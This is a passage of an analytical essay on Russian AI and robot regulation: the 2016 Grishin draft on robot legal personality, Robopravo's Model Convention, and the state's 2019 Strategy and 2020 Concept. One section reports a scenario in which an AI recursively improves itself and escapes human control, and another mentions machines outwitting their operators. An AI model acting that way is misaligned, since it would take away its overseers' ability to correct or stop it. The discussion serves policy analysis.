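# What followed Dmitry Grishin's 2016 robot bill: Robopravo and Russian AI regulation

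## The 2016 Grishin draft: making some robots limited legal persons

The Grishin draft was a December 2016 proposal to amend Russia's Civil Code so that certain robots could hold property, sign contracts and owe debts in their own name. Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder and at the time chairman of the Russian internet company Mail.ru Group, commissioned it through his robotics investment fund, Grishin Robotics. Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, lawyers at the international firm Dentons, wrote the text, which parliament never enacted.

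Over the next decade Russian lawyers and officials tried other approaches. Robopravo, a research centre that Naumov helped found in early 2017, wrote a model convention. The state adopted an AI strategy and a plan for regulation, then allowed temporary legal experiments, and in March 2026 published a framework bill on AI. The Grishin draft could have influenced these efforts by putting robots on the public agenda, through the people who had worked on it, or by supplying wording for later rules. Evidence for one of these kinds of influence would not establish the others.

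### The legal background

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. People and companies have it, but cars and dogs don't, so their owners make the contracts and answer the lawsuits that involve them. Evgeny Sukhanov (2026), in *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization*, explains that a company exists to separate some property from that of its founders. Creditors can claim against the separated property, and the founders generally owe nothing more.

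Russian law also has a category called the source of increased danger, which includes objects such as cars. Under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, whoever lawfully possesses such an object, whether the owner or someone else such as a lessee, pays for the harm it does, even without fault. *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, 2018) traces the rule to the Soviet Russian code of 1922. In 2010 the Supreme Court tied the category to activities that are more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control them.

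Grishin's lawyers drafted a federal law because only a federal law can amend the Civil Code, and no lower-ranking act could have made robots legal persons against the Code. A federal law must pass both houses of parliament and be signed by the president. A presidential decree is binding but may not contradict a federal law. A government order ranks lower still and usually deals with plans and administration. The cabinet used one to approve its *Concept for the Development of Regulation of AI and Robotics* (2020).

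### What the draft contained

The full text of the draft appears in Arkhipov and Naumov (2017), *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*. The draft defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its own actions and assess their consequences, using information from its surroundings and without full human control. Software counts only as part of a separate device meant to act physically and autonomously, at least some of the time. The draft therefore excludes a stock-trading algorithm, however independent it is, but covers similar code inside a courier robot.

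Under the draft, most robots would have stayed ordinary property. A robot would become a "robot-agent", with limited legal personality, only after its manufacturer had entered the model in a state register and its owner had publicly declared that this particular robot had begun to operate in that status. Registration was voluntary. Until both conditions were met, the law would treat the robot's actions as those of its possessor.

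A robot-agent had separate property and answered for its debts with it. It could acquire rights and duties in its own name and, where a statute allowed, take part in civil proceedings. The limits were considerable:

- The government decided which kinds of activity were open to robot-agents and could add further restrictions.
- Only owners who were people or companies could represent a robot-agent in court.
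- Every robot-agent needed an emergency function with which the other party could call in a human when a legal conflict exceeded the machine's abilities. The dealings then stopped until the owner or possessor stepped in.
- A person or company managed the robot-agent by changing its software parameters, and the rules on a company's highest governing body could apply to that manager by analogy.

Article 138 applied to all civilian robots and prohibited anyone who built, serviced or operated them from including parts or functions knowingly intended to harm people or break Russian law. According to EWDN's *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation* (2017), which drew on the newspaper Vedomosti, Grishin had publicly described four situations that would count as crimes, including building a killer robot and disabling the safeguards that stop a robot from harming people. But the printed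 amendments change only the Civil Code and contain no criminal penalties.

### A delivery robot under the draft

Suppose a supermarket chain owns a delivery robot and leases it to a courier firm. The model is on the register, the chain has made its declaration, and the government allows robot-agents to trade in this field. The chain puts 200,000 roubles at the robot's disposal. The robot then contracts in its own name to buy batteries for 300,000 roubles and cannot pay.

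The supplier can claim against the robot's separate property. Article 127.3 also makes the owner and the possessor liable, but only up to the value of the property they own and have handed to the robot. The natural reading is that this is the same 200,000 roubles, so the supplier loses the remaining 100,000. But the draft is unclear about who owns this money. Article 127.1 gives the robot property of its own, while Article 127.3 describes property that still belongs to the owner or possessor. If the money still belongs to the chain, the chain's other creditors may be able to seize it before the supplier does. The draft also sets no minimum sum. The government could have imposed one, but without it a chain could send out a robot-agent with almost no property to meet claims.

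If the robot instead buys the batteries as the chain's representative, the contract binds the chain, which owes the full price. This requires a public declaration and an electronically signed record in the robot's information system, and the chain must tell the supplier about the robot's authority beforehand. Without these steps, Article 127.4 treats the robot as acting for itself. This gives owners an incentive to skip the steps, since doing so could reduce their liability.

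A week later the robot knocks down a pedestrian. For such injuries, the robot-agent is property again. If its design or software makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it, it counts as a source of increased danger, and the courier firm, as its possessor, pays regardless of fault. The 200,000-rouble limit does not seem to apply, because Article 127.3 puts such claims under Article 1079, which has no cap.

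The pedestrian would be as well protected as someone hit by a car if not for another clause of Article 127.3. In every case the article covers, the owner and possessor are not liable if they prove that the grounds for liability arose from the acts of whoever developed, made or maintained the robot. Article 1079 gives the possessor of a car with failed brakes no such defence. With a robot, the pedestrian would have to claim against the manufacturer or repair firm, which would be liable even if not at fault but might be abroad or insolvent.

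Article 1079 would not apply where robot-agents "act as subjects" and make deals in their own name. If the robot was collecting its batteries when it hit the pedestrian, the courier firm could argue that the accident was part of the battery deal and that the cap applied. A court would probably reject this argument because the pedestrian was not a party to the contract, but the wording does not rule it out. It is also unclear which rule governs a light, slow robot that poses no special danger.

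The draft permits a robot-agent to be the possessor. The robot would then owe the pedestrian compensation regardless of fault and pay it from whatever property it had. The draft does not require insurance to cover any shortfall.

### The authors' case and their programme

Arkhipov and Naumov based their model on companies. On one theory of the legal entity, a company is a fiction that exists because the law created it. If legislators could create one artificial person for a useful purpose, they could conceivably create another. Grishin drew looser comparisons. According to Kremlyov and Vimyatnina's *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics*, he likened robots both to animals, which act independently without being persons, and to companies, as a "special legal design".

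The two lawyers thought robot personality was probably not yet a pressing practical question, but was worth working out in advance. They argued more convincingly that lawmakers had come late to cars and aviation, and were now regulating the internet with what they called patches. Complex machine tools stay inside factories, they said, but robots were about to leave such closed settings, and once disputes over robot accidents became common it would be too late to design a coherent system. This is a good reason to start the debate early, but it gives little reason to prefer personality over simpler rules on who pays.

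The authors said they wanted a debate. The amendments were a deliberately simplified starting point, and the authors stressed that they did not claim the text was fit for direct use in lawmaking. TheLawyerMag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that the government aimed to enact the draft early the next year, which does not fit the authors' account. Dentons (2017) later said in a press release that the document had started the discussion of systematic regulation in Russia, but the firm was describing its own work. In February 2017 Vyacheslav Volodin, speaker of the lower house of parliament, said that laws on relations between robots and humans could be in place as early as 2022. EWDN reported his remarks alongside Grishin's proposal without showing that one had prompted the other.

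Arkhipov and Naumov also set out how Russia should proceed, in four steps:

1. The state settles its priorities and adopts a concept for developing robotics, with a part on law.
2. Parliament passes a basic law on robotics. It classifies robots, sets out the rights and duties of makers, sellers, possessors and users, provides for the registration of models, and fixes the criteria for treating a robot as a source of increased danger.
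3. Parliament amends other legislation as a package, including the civil, criminal and administrative codes and the laws on consumer protection, road safety and health care.
4. Government agencies adjust their own regulations and procedures.

Under this programme, changes to the Civil Code belong to the third step. The Grishin draft proposed them before the earlier steps had been taken, so it repeatedly refers to "federal legislation on robotics" that did not exist.

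### The dispute over legal personality

Many Russian critics of robot personhood begin their argument with will. Gennady Uvarkin (2026), in *The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites Valery Zorkin, the chairman of the Constitutional Court, as saying that nothing can be a subject of law without a will and interests. Uvarkin distinguishes a person's autonomy from a machine's ability to work unsupervised. He gives the example of two chatbots that Facebook built in 2017 to negotiate with each other. They developed their own language but never refused the task, and in his view only a refusal would have been a sign of autonomy.

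Gadis Gadzhiev, himself a Constitutional Court judge at the time, and Elena Voinikanis took the opposite view. They point out that the Latin *persona* meant a mask, and that Roman jurists used the word for a role in law rather than the human being who held it. Indian courts have recognised Hindu idols as legal persons, and in 2000 India's Supreme Court did the same for the Sikh scripture. Alexander Rybin (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law*, adds that an adult whom a court has declared incapable remains a subject of law despite depending entirely on a guardian.

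These examples show that a legal system can recognise persons that have no will of their own, but not that it should recognise robots. For Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, that depends on the advantages and disadvantages, and the main advantage would be a better allocation of liability. They imagine a self-learning drone that injures someone. The maker should pay if the software was defective, and the owner should pay if they trained the drone badly. But a machine that learns is by definition not fully predictable, and sometimes nobody will be able to trace the injury to the maker or the owner. A robot with its own funds, perhaps supported by insurance, could then compensate the victim. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis accept that the case for legal personality becomes doubtful if the robot cannot pay.

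Their defence only partly fits the Grishin draft. They took its robot-agents to be fairly simple programs for making deals, although the draft excludes software that is not built into an autonomous device. The draft also makes the possessor of a dangerous robot pay for harm even when not at fault, so a victim would rarely need the robot's own money.

Sukhanov argues that AI cannot in principle be a legal person, because taking part in civil dealings means answering for the results with one's own assets, and AI has none. He suspects that those who propose personality for AI want to move liability away from developers and operators, and he regards the 2026 bill's refusal to make AI a legal person as almost its only merit. Grishin's draft partly meets the objection about assets, since a robot-agent would have had separate property. But all of that property would have come from people or companies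 who could decide how little to hand over, and for contract debts that is close to the shift of risk that Sukhanov fears. His position on injuries is largely the same as the draft's. He wants AI treated as a source of increased danger, and he relies on the same Supreme Court wording that the draft's addition to Article 1079 echoes.

Uvarkin raises the most damaging objection, and he directs it at Arkhipov and Naumov by name. He argues that a company's will can always be traced to human beings, however complicated its structure, whereas a robot-agent is a fiction with no people inside it. The draft weakens this objection by giving each robot-agent a manager, but then it is hard to see why the new fiction is needed. Anyone who wants to limit the risk of running a delivery robot can already set up a company to own it, and Uvarkin finds no task that an electronic person could perform and a company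 could not. In his view, an electronic person would let the people who actually caused the harm escape liability.

Rybin offers the most developed alternative, a "quasi-subject" status modelled on the Roman slave. He agrees that a shared status as legal fictions is not enough to bring AI under the rules for companies. Roman law treated slaves as things, but a slave could run a business with a *peculium*, a fund the master had set aside. Creditors sued the master, whose liability was limited to the value of the fund. Article 127.3 of the Grishin draft works in almost the same way for contracts. The Roman example shows that such an arrangement can work, but Russian businesses can use limited companies instead, which Roman masters did not have.

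Rybin reports that Filipova and Koroteev (2023), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, consider full legal personality inadvisable and would classify AI systems as objects of civil rights, with a special category of "electronic agent" for those that carry out legally significant acts. This category would include purely virtual systems, which the Grishin draft did not cover.

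## Robopravo and the 2017 Model Convention: general rules for robots and AI

The Grishin draft relied on a general law on robotics that did not exist. Within a year Viktor Naumov, one of the draft's two authors, had helped write general rules, though for the whole world rather than for Russia. He and Andrey Neznamov, another lawyer at Dentons, published version 1.0 of their Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence in November 2017 through Robopravo, a nonprofit research centre they had set up early that year.

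### A research centre close to a law firm

In September 2017 Dentons described Robopravo as a "virtual platform" that brought robotics experts together. The description accompanied a cooperation agreement between the firm and the centre, whose two founders both worked for Dentons. The centre drafted legal acts, studied foreign regulation and researched particular uses of robots in Russia.

The centre also published a free monthly digest. The November 2017 issue has 54 pages of press cuttings, legal articles and interviews, with the full text of the convention towards the end. Dentons supported the digest, and two of the firm's staff helped compile it. The "partner news" included a report that a new tax partner had joined Dentons.

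Robopravo also had a useful contact in parliament. Sergey Zhigarev, who wrote the foreword to that issue, sat on the centre's expert council and chaired the committee on economic policy, industry and innovation in the State Duma, the lower house.

### Neznamov's case for a convention

Neznamov explained his reasons in a late 2017 interview with Realnoe Vremya, *We must not allow to destroy mankind*. Scientists, lawyers and governments had proposed rules for robots, he said, but nobody had gathered them into one document. South Korea had announced a robot ethics charter in 2007, but hardly anyone had seen the text. Russia was also falling behind in practical matters. Most countries that used drones heavily already had a body of law on them, while Russia's rules were only starting to appear.

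Neznamov also argued that lawyers had to step in if there was even a 0.000001% chance that "strong AI" could destroy humanity, as some experts feared. He described a scenario taken from the writers Nick Bostrom and James Barrat, in which an AI works day and night on better versions of itself until it is millions of times smarter than people and escapes their control.

His figure is one chance in 100 million. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that amounts to an expected loss of 75 lives. Neznamov himself counted fewer road deaths among the benefits of robots, and a rule that delayed safer cars could easily lead to more than 75 deaths. The expected loss is far larger if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred does not need an argument from tiny probabilities. Either way, the argument shows at most that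 the danger deserves attention, not that a given rule would reduce it.

In his other examples, which were closer to ordinary engineering problems, an AI running a power grid, an aircraft or a nuclear plant simply fails. Backups and manual controls can deal with much of that, but they might be of little use against a machine that outwits its operators. Neznamov still called the robots of his day "an absolute boon" and did not want laws to hold up development.

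### Safety rules for every kind of robot

The convention covers all robots, whatever their purpose, mobility or autonomy, as well as cyber-physical systems with AI, meaning machines in which software monitors and controls physical processes. Its rules bind everyone involved, from researchers and investors to owners, regulators and users. The Grishin draft defined "robot" precisely, but Article 3 of the convention adopts whatever the word generally means in a given country, and uses the international standard ISO 8373:2012 where no meaning is settled. The same machine could count as a robot in one country but not in another, which fits poorly with the convention's aim of making rules uniform.

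Article 6 requires the greatest possible safety for people, society and the state, and prohibits harm to humans, other living things or their environment. No delivery robot could literally meet that standard. Article 9 sets a more practical one, that using robots in an activity should not expose anyone to a greater risk to life or health than they would face without the robots.

Robots could reduce total deaths and still put some people at greater risk. Suppose delivery vans with human drivers kill eight pedestrians and two cyclists a year in a city, and robots doing the same rounds would kill one pedestrian and three cyclists. Total deaths would fall from ten to four, but cyclists would be worse off. Since the article protects each person from added risk, the cyclists would have a good case against the robots.

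Several articles deal with control:

- Article 15 requires robots to be under human control, direct or indirect, as far as is possible and justified for their type.
- Article 16 requires a "black box" that constantly records a robot's operating conditions and everything it does.
- Article 17 requires a "red button", an immediate or emergency shutdown, on robots that physically interact with people without direct human control.

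Article 14 is much stricter. Any harmful effect that an especially dangerous robot may have on people because of its design and purpose must occur only under another person's direct control. Article 13 lists highly automated vehicles among such robots, along with medical, implanted and military ones. Read strictly, the two articles would rule out a car with nobody at the controls, even one that passed the test of equal risk.

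The black box is the most useful of these devices for tracing an injury to the maker or owner of a machine that learns, the problem Gadzhiev and Voinikanis raised. But Article 16 gives only the authorities and those responsible for the robot access to the recording. The pedestrian whom the courier firm's robot knocked down would presumably need a court or an official to obtain it.

The convention also doesn't establish who has to compensate the pedestrian. Article 28 makes a robot's creators, and anyone else able to affect compliance, responsible for ensuring that the rules on its operation are followed. The convention has no provisions on compensation, insurance or limits to liability, which the Grishin draft covered in the most detail. *Principles for Regulating the Development and Circulation of Programs and Robots* (Ruslan Ibragimov and Taisiya Chirkova, 2017), published in the same digest,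 went further. It proposed that the more a program had learned, the more responsibility should fall on the person who trained it, and suggested a ban on contracts that push liability onto users.

Article 8 is the oddest of the safety rules. It forbids "intelligent robots" to harm people, or to let them come to harm through inaction, unless the harm is forced and justified and helps to prevent greater harm. This is the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, with an exception added. Yet the preamble warns that Asimov's laws may mislead the public into thinking that engineers will build them into every machine. The rule is also addressed to robots, although Article 4 says the convention is for the people and organizations that deal with them. It makes sense only as an instruction to designers, whom Article 21 requires to build robots that can comply.

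### The presumption that AI is dangerous

Three articles apply specifically to AI. Under Article 30, developers, researchers and their funders must consider public feeling and may not dismiss the view that AI could have irreversible consequences and pose existential risks. Under Article 31, they must presume that any AI technology, finished or still in development, is dangerous to people until someone proves otherwise. Article 32 prohibits any interaction between a person and an AI unless the person has been told of it and consents.

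According to *The First International Convention on Robotics* (McNabb, 2018), the convention drew on the European Charter on Robotics and the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference on AI. The Dentons press release that McNabb quotes describes the black box and the red button as existing ideas, and lists the category of higher-risk robots and a presumption of danger among the new proposals. The release's English wording misstates this presumption as "conscious interaction with AI is dangerous", apparently by combining Articles 31 and 32.

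It makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers, who know more about their systems than anyone else and profit from them. Drug manufacturers similarly have to show that a drug is acceptably safe for a stated use before selling it. But a medicines regulator can examine trials, apply a standard and refuse approval. Article 31 provides for none of this. It doesn't define danger, set a standard of proof or say who decides whether it has been met. For dangerous robots, Article 13 at least makes public authorities responsible for setting requirements and checking compliance. For AI, the people who must presume the danger also stand to gain from deciding that they have disproved it.

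The convention's test of equal risk could fill part of the gap. A developer might rebut the presumption for one use, such as reading X-rays, by showing in trials that patients fare no worse than with a doctor alone. An independent body would have to check the trials, and check again whenever learning changed the system's behaviour. One of the new international institutions that Article 41 calls for could do this, though the article doesn't suggest it.

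This would not work for human extinction, the danger that most worried Neznamov. Nobody can test for it in a trial, and a system that has behaved well so far may behave differently once it is more capable. No developer could provide proof if that means certainty, and if a reasonable argument is enough, the result depends on who judges it. The article also attaches no consequence to failing to rebut the presumption. Developers who fail may carry on, so in practice the article calls for little more than a cautious attitude.

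The consent rule, by contrast, is too strict to follow. In the same month, a senior vice-president of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that AI would decide the vast majority of the bank's consumer loans in 2018. It would be feasible to ask each borrower for consent, but not everyone who walks past a delivery robot. Article 25, on disclosing that a machine is a robot, allows exceptions for the circumstances and the robot's purpose, but the consent rule in Article 32 allows none.

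### Military robots

Articles 34 to 37 apply the existing law of armed conflict to robots. Military robots must be built with limits that match this law and that nobody can alter. Users must not use them to harm civilians. They must also do what they can to avoid or minimise death and injury among enemy troops, which is stricter than the ordinary law of war.

The digest contained evidence that no one could yet build such limits. It reprinted an article in which Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said machines were too primitive to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge whether incidental harm was proportionate. He thought it might take decades to build machines that could.

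The convention does not include the express ban on autonomous weapons that many campaigners wanted. Articles 7 and 14 come close by forbidding robots that can deliberately harm people on their own initiative and requiring direct control of dangerous ones. But Article 7 allows for exceptions elsewhere in the convention, and it is unclear whether the military articles are among them. For war crimes, Article 37 applies the rules for crimes committed by the people who control the robots, but it does not cover cases in which nobody was controlling the robot.

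### Voluntary rules

No state had signed the convention, which had no procedure for joining or enforcement. Until it became binding, Article 38 let anyone in the field declare that they followed some or all of its rules. A manufacturer could, for example, advertise that its robots had red buttons while ignoring the presumption of danger. But voluntary use would have let companies find out which rules worked before any parliament fixed them in law. The drafters plainly expected revisions, and Neznamov told Realnoe Vremya that they did not insist on the UN adopting the text unchanged.

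### How much came from the Grishin draft

Anna Balashova's *The Last Law of Robotics* (RBC, 2017) gives the clearest account of the link between the two texts. A representative of Robopravo told Balashova that Grishin's amendments had been the "impetus" for the convention, but that the two documents hardly overlapped in substance. The representative said the "Grishin law" had set off a wide discussion that, together with other factors, raised the question of passing laws on robotics in general, beyond changes to the Civil Code.

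In a press release that does not mention Robopravo, Dentons (2018) later described a closer connection, saying its lawyers had written the convention "building on the work they had done for Grishin Robotics". Both accounts come from interested parties. They are compatible if the lawyers drew on experience and contacts from that work rather than its wording, and the texts mostly support that reading. Naumov is the obvious personal link. Vladislav Arkhipov, the draft's other author, did not sign the convention, though he spoke alongside Naumov and Neznamov at a St Petersburg forum that November.

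The draft would have changed Russian rules on property, contracts and liability, while the convention is mostly about how people anywhere should design and operate machines. Their few similarities are loose. Both prohibit robots made to hurt people, but that idea is much older than either. Both provide for an emergency, but the draft's function called in a human to settle a legal conflict, while the convention's red button stops the machine. By late 2017 the red button was also being discussed elsewhere, including by Igor Drozdov, chairman of the board of the Skolkovo innovation foundation, who was asking how the law should provide for one.

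The convention returns to the Grishin draft's central idea in one place, Article 29, which allows robots to take part in civil dealings as independent persons, and even to own other robots, where the applicable law expressly says so. The article would have almost no legal effect, because it would change nothing unless a country had already made robots legal persons, and such a country would not need it. But it did keep the convention compatible with the draft, should Russia ever pass it.

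Ownership of robots by other robots goes beyond what the draft had worked out. The draft let only human or corporate owners represent a robot-agent in court, so a robot-agent owned by another robot-agent would have had no representative. Article 29 leaves such problems to national law.

The convention fits better with the programme Arkhipov and Naumov published alongside the draft, in which the state would settle its general approach before amending the codes. Robopravo returned to that first step, but with an international text that no Russian body had asked for.

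### Reception in Moscow

Robopravo sent the convention to the State Duma, the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the UN. Zhigarev confirmed to RBC, through an aide, that his committee would consider it in the first half of 2018, along with proposals for legislation on robotics. The text would reach the Duma after a broad public discussion. Zhigarev was a member of Robopravo's expert council, so his statement showed that the centre had access to parliament but was weak evidence that parliament was interested. He was more guarded in his foreword to the digest, writing only that such a convention might become a first step towards global cooperation.

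There is no known record of the committee holding the review. It may have discussed the text without publishing anything, but no bill or recommendation is known to have followed.

The convention was still a draft on 20 May 2019, when its drafters presented it at the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank. RIAC's account (2019) does not mention a Duma review. The audience included officials from the Foreign Ministry, an adviser to the interior minister and Microsoft's technology policy director.

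Ilya Rogachev, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for new challenges and threats, raised the main political obstacle. He said states were studying robots and AI as weapons and would find it hard to agree on universal rules in an area so close to their national interests. Andrey Krutskikh, the president's special representative on information security, thought legal standards would work if countries developed them under the UN, where Russia had already won a resolution on information security. His view was encouraging for the convention's aim, but it implied that diplomats would draft the standards.

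Others doubted that one text could cover so much. The participants agreed that experts had no common terminology, and the authors replied that "robot" did not have a single definition and never would. Elena Seredkina, a philosopher from Perm, pointed to Germany, which regulated driverless vehicles and robot nurses separately. A rule for driverless vehicles can specify who must be able to stop the car and how quickly, whereas Article 17 has to suit every machine that touches a person.

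Naumov and Neznamov promised a revised version for the council's next AI conference, the Foreign Ministry and international organisations, but no such version has been found. The May 2019 meeting is the last known record of Robopravo, which Neznamov was still directing. No formal announcement of its closure has been found.

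## The 2019 strategy and the 2020 concept: removing legal barriers to AI

When Naumov and Neznamov presented their convention to diplomats in May 2019, the Russian government had been working on its own approach for at least eighteen months. It wanted Russia to adopt AI quickly and saw existing law largely as an obstacle. It set out this position in the National Strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019, and in the 2020 Concept, the cabinet's plan for regulation until 2024.

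### The Digital Economy programme

The approach developed within the Digital Economy programme, the government's plan for spreading digital technology. The Skolkovo foundation ran the programme's work on regulation. In November 2017, the month Robopravo published its convention, Skolkovo's Igor Drozdov reported that about 400 experts from business and academia, working in 14 groups, had found some 250 legal barriers to digital technologies. He added that removing them would not require 250 amendments, since one amendment could sometimes remove several.

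Robopravo's November 2017 digest reprinted his remarks, along with a news report specifically about AI and robots. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of the mobile operator MTS who led the programme's working group on regulation, said a draft concept for regulating AI and robots might be ready in 2018. Savva Shipov, a deputy minister of economic development, was less keen on concepts in general, saying the planners had tried to do without most of them and go straight to specific amendments.

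The 2020 Concept could therefore plausibly have arisen without Grishin. The programme's experts were looking for obstacles across the digital economy, and they would probably have reached AI even if nobody had proposed making robots legal persons. But Ibragimov spoke almost a year after the Grishin draft appeared, so the draft may have helped draw the planners' attention to robots.

In 2018 Skolkovo's centre for digital regulation commissioned a study from Dentons, whose lawyers had drafted Grishin's bill. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) call it a comprehensive study of the problem of a general AI law. They do not claim that the Concept drew on it, though it would have been a natural source.

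### The National Strategy

The *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in CSET's English translation, makes an economic case for developing AI quickly. It cites estimates that investment in AI had tripled between 2014 and 2017 to about $40 billion, and that the world market would grow from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion by 2024. It says that a few leading players were already making it hard for others to compete, and that Russia would fall behind if it developed AI too slowly. Paragraph 48 applies this reasoning to law, warning that excessive regulation could significantly slow the spread of AI.

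The Strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. On specific tasks, the set must produce results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. It includes infrastructure, software and data processing. The Strategy lists robotics separately, as a related area in which AI is a necessary component.

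This definition has almost nothing in common with the one in the Grishin draft, which described a physical device that acts and assesses the consequences. Read literally, it also has the odd effect of excluding any learning system that does its job worse than a person. Neznamov (2019), in *Legal Aspects of the Implementation of the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence until 2030*, stressed that the definition was meant only for the Strategy. The cabinet nevertheless adopted the Strategy's terms in the 2020 Concept.

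Seven principles apply to anyone carrying out the Strategy. Three protect people affected by AI:

- **Rights:** the state must protect human rights, including the right to work.
- **Security:** nobody may use AI to harm people or companies on purpose, and developers and users must reduce the risk of other harm.
- **Transparency:** it must be possible to explain how an AI system reaches its results, and users must have access to information about its algorithms.

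The other four principles are industrial policy. They favour Russian technology, close ties between research and industry, the use of existing support measures, and competition among Russian organisations. The principle of transparency fits badly with paragraph 8, which acknowledges that neural networks are extremely hard to interpret. The strategy does not address cases where the most accurate system is one that nobody can explain.

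Paragraph 49 lists seven regulatory tasks:

1. Give developers easier access to data, mostly anonymised, including data held by state bodies and hospitals.
2. Set special conditions for using data, including personal data, in research and development.
3. Simplify the testing and introduction of AI, and let AI systems take some decisions, except those that might infringe people's rights.
4. Remove administrative barriers to exporting civilian AI products.
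5. Create common standards and a way to certify products.
6. Improve the terms on which the state and private investors fund AI together.
7. Write ethical rules for how people and AI interact.

Most of these tasks would help developers, and only the last is mainly about restraint. The strategy called for the necessary legal conditions to be in place by 2024, and for a flexible system of regulation by 2030 that would guarantee public safety and encourage AI development.

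Neznamov wrote that he was a co-developer of the Strategy. Two years earlier he had wanted developers to presume that any AI was dangerous, and had warned that strong AI might destroy humanity. The Strategy instead makes strong AI a goal of basic research. It acknowledges that strong AI might have negative consequences, but attributes them to the social and technological changes that would come with it. Neznamov was only one of the contributors, so the text is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

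Putin revised the Strategy in February 2024. TASS reported that the amendments were about 40 pages long and cited foreign sanctions and market changes in 2022 and 2023 as new challenges. The amendments added definitions of large generative models and "trustworthy" AI, and made state subsidies conditional on the recipient's use of AI.

Neznamov and colleagues count 28 regulatory areas in the revised Strategy, up from nine in the original. The original paragraph lists only seven tasks, as does Neznamov's 2019 article, and the later article does not explain the difference. More areas of regulation did not mean more restrictions. Many of the new aims concerned access to data, and the revised Strategy called for removing unjustified limits on large generative models, partly by settling how far developers were responsible for them.

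### The 2020 Concept

The cabinet approved the 2020 Concept on 19 August 2020. Ministries had to follow it when they made policy and drafted rules, and had three months to propose ways of carrying it out. The Concept gave the public no new rights, so a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot could not have sued anyone for violating it.

The Concept aimed to decide how the law should change so that people could develop and use AI and robots safely, to prepare for regulating the new relationships that would result, and to identify legal barriers. According to ICT.Moscow's *Concept for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence and robotics until 2024* (2020), Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said the Concept was meant to create favourable conditions and remove barriers in fields "from medicine to space", and that the technology must be safe for people.

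The first of the Concept's ten principles is "stimulation as the basis of regulation". The second allows restrictions where AI or robots pose an objectively high risk of harm to people, their rights, or the interests of society and the state. Other principles encourage industry to regulate itself, require officials to assess the risks to life and health, and call for a balance between the interests of developers and consumers.

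There is a good case for starting with barriers. Many rules assume that a person is at the controls because there was no alternative when they were written. The Concept noted that Russian transport law generally prohibited or severely limited automated vehicles without an operator. If such vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, those rules cause avoidable deaths. Officials who relax them in a controlled way will also learn more about the dangers before they write permanent rules.

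But a rule that a developer sees as a barrier may protect someone else. The drafters listed the slow registration of medical robots and the shortage of patient data among the key barriers in medicine. Registration takes time partly because an official has to check whether the device is safe, and limits on the use of medical records protect patients' privacy. The drafters did ask for safeguards on personal data, but a list of barriers is little help in deciding which rules do more good than harm.

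The Concept also reverses the Model Convention's burden of proof. It does not treat the use of AI or robots as in itself a reason for restrictions, and it requires officials to weigh the probable harm against the expected benefit before imposing any. Officials may struggle to show that a risk is high before an accident happens, since the developers have most of the information.

It is also unclear whether the law was holding developers back very much. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which only 35% of Russian AI developers considered regulation a major obstacle in 2021. The share fell to 22% in 2023, which may mean that the policy was working.

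### Legal personality and liability

The Concept does not discuss legal personality for robots or AI. It leaves the most disputed questions open and lists seven problems that then had no agreed solution anywhere in the world, including liability, the delegation of decisions to machines and rights in works made with AI.

The 2020 concept's approach to liability still left little room for a robot-agent. It called for gradual improvement of existing rules because the technology of the time did not require radical changes. Making a machine liable for its debts with its own property would have been a radical change. The concept recommended further work on who should be liable for harm done by highly autonomous systems, on liability without fault, and on ways to compensate victims, such as liability insurance and compensation funds.

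Insurance would answer Gadzhiev and Voinikanis's main argument for giving robots legal personality. An insurer could pay the pedestrian just as well as a robot with its own funds could, and the robot could remain property.

The 2020 concept reported that insurance for AI and robots was either unavailable or unreasonably expensive because no rules covered it. It proposed deciding when insurance should be compulsory only after the government had developed regulations and technical standards, which would also allow time to collect the statistics insurers need to set prices. But companies may hesitate to use robots without insurance, and until they use them there will be few accidents to count. Limited trials are one way around this problem.

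The Concept addresses contracts made by machines, the main function of a robot-agent, only as a consumer protection issue. It warns that consumers cannot always predict the behaviour of systems that automate deals, but opposes any additional restrictions before 2024. Ordinary contract law would still apply if the supermarket's robot ordered batteries it couldn't pay for.

They also advised against putting a single definition of "AI" or "robot" into law during this period, because different industries might need different definitions and experts were to agree on the terminology first. The government later changed course. According to Kapranov and Samusenko's *The Government Has Submitted a Bill on Supporting Neural Networks to the State Duma* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the new bill's main task was to introduce a basic definition of AI into Russian law and to give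 priority to domestic AI.

### Human control and robots

The Concept includes human control among its five ethical requirements, but only "to the extent possible" given how autonomous the system needs to be. The makers of a robot designed to work alone could therefore argue that very little control was possible. The Concept is more cautious about decisions with legal effects. It would let AI make only selected ones, where this made sense and did not threaten basic rights, and it calls for a procedure for reviewing decisions that public bodies have made with AI. In city management, however, it calls for people to move from taking part in each action to setting goals and supervising.

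Several of these provisions resemble the Model Convention, whose Article 15 had a similar qualification on human control. Both texts oppose machines that can deliberately harm people on their own initiative, although the Concept calls for restricting them only "as a general rule". The Concept also mentions a "red button" and a "black box", but it only directs officials to clarify whether, and in which cases, potentially harmful systems should have them.

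These parallels are the best textual evidence that Robopravo's work influenced a state document, especially since Neznamov reportedly helped write both texts. They are not conclusive, because the red button and the black box were already familiar ideas in 2017. None of the parallels can be traced to the Grishin draft.

On robotics, the Concept goes through one industry at a time:

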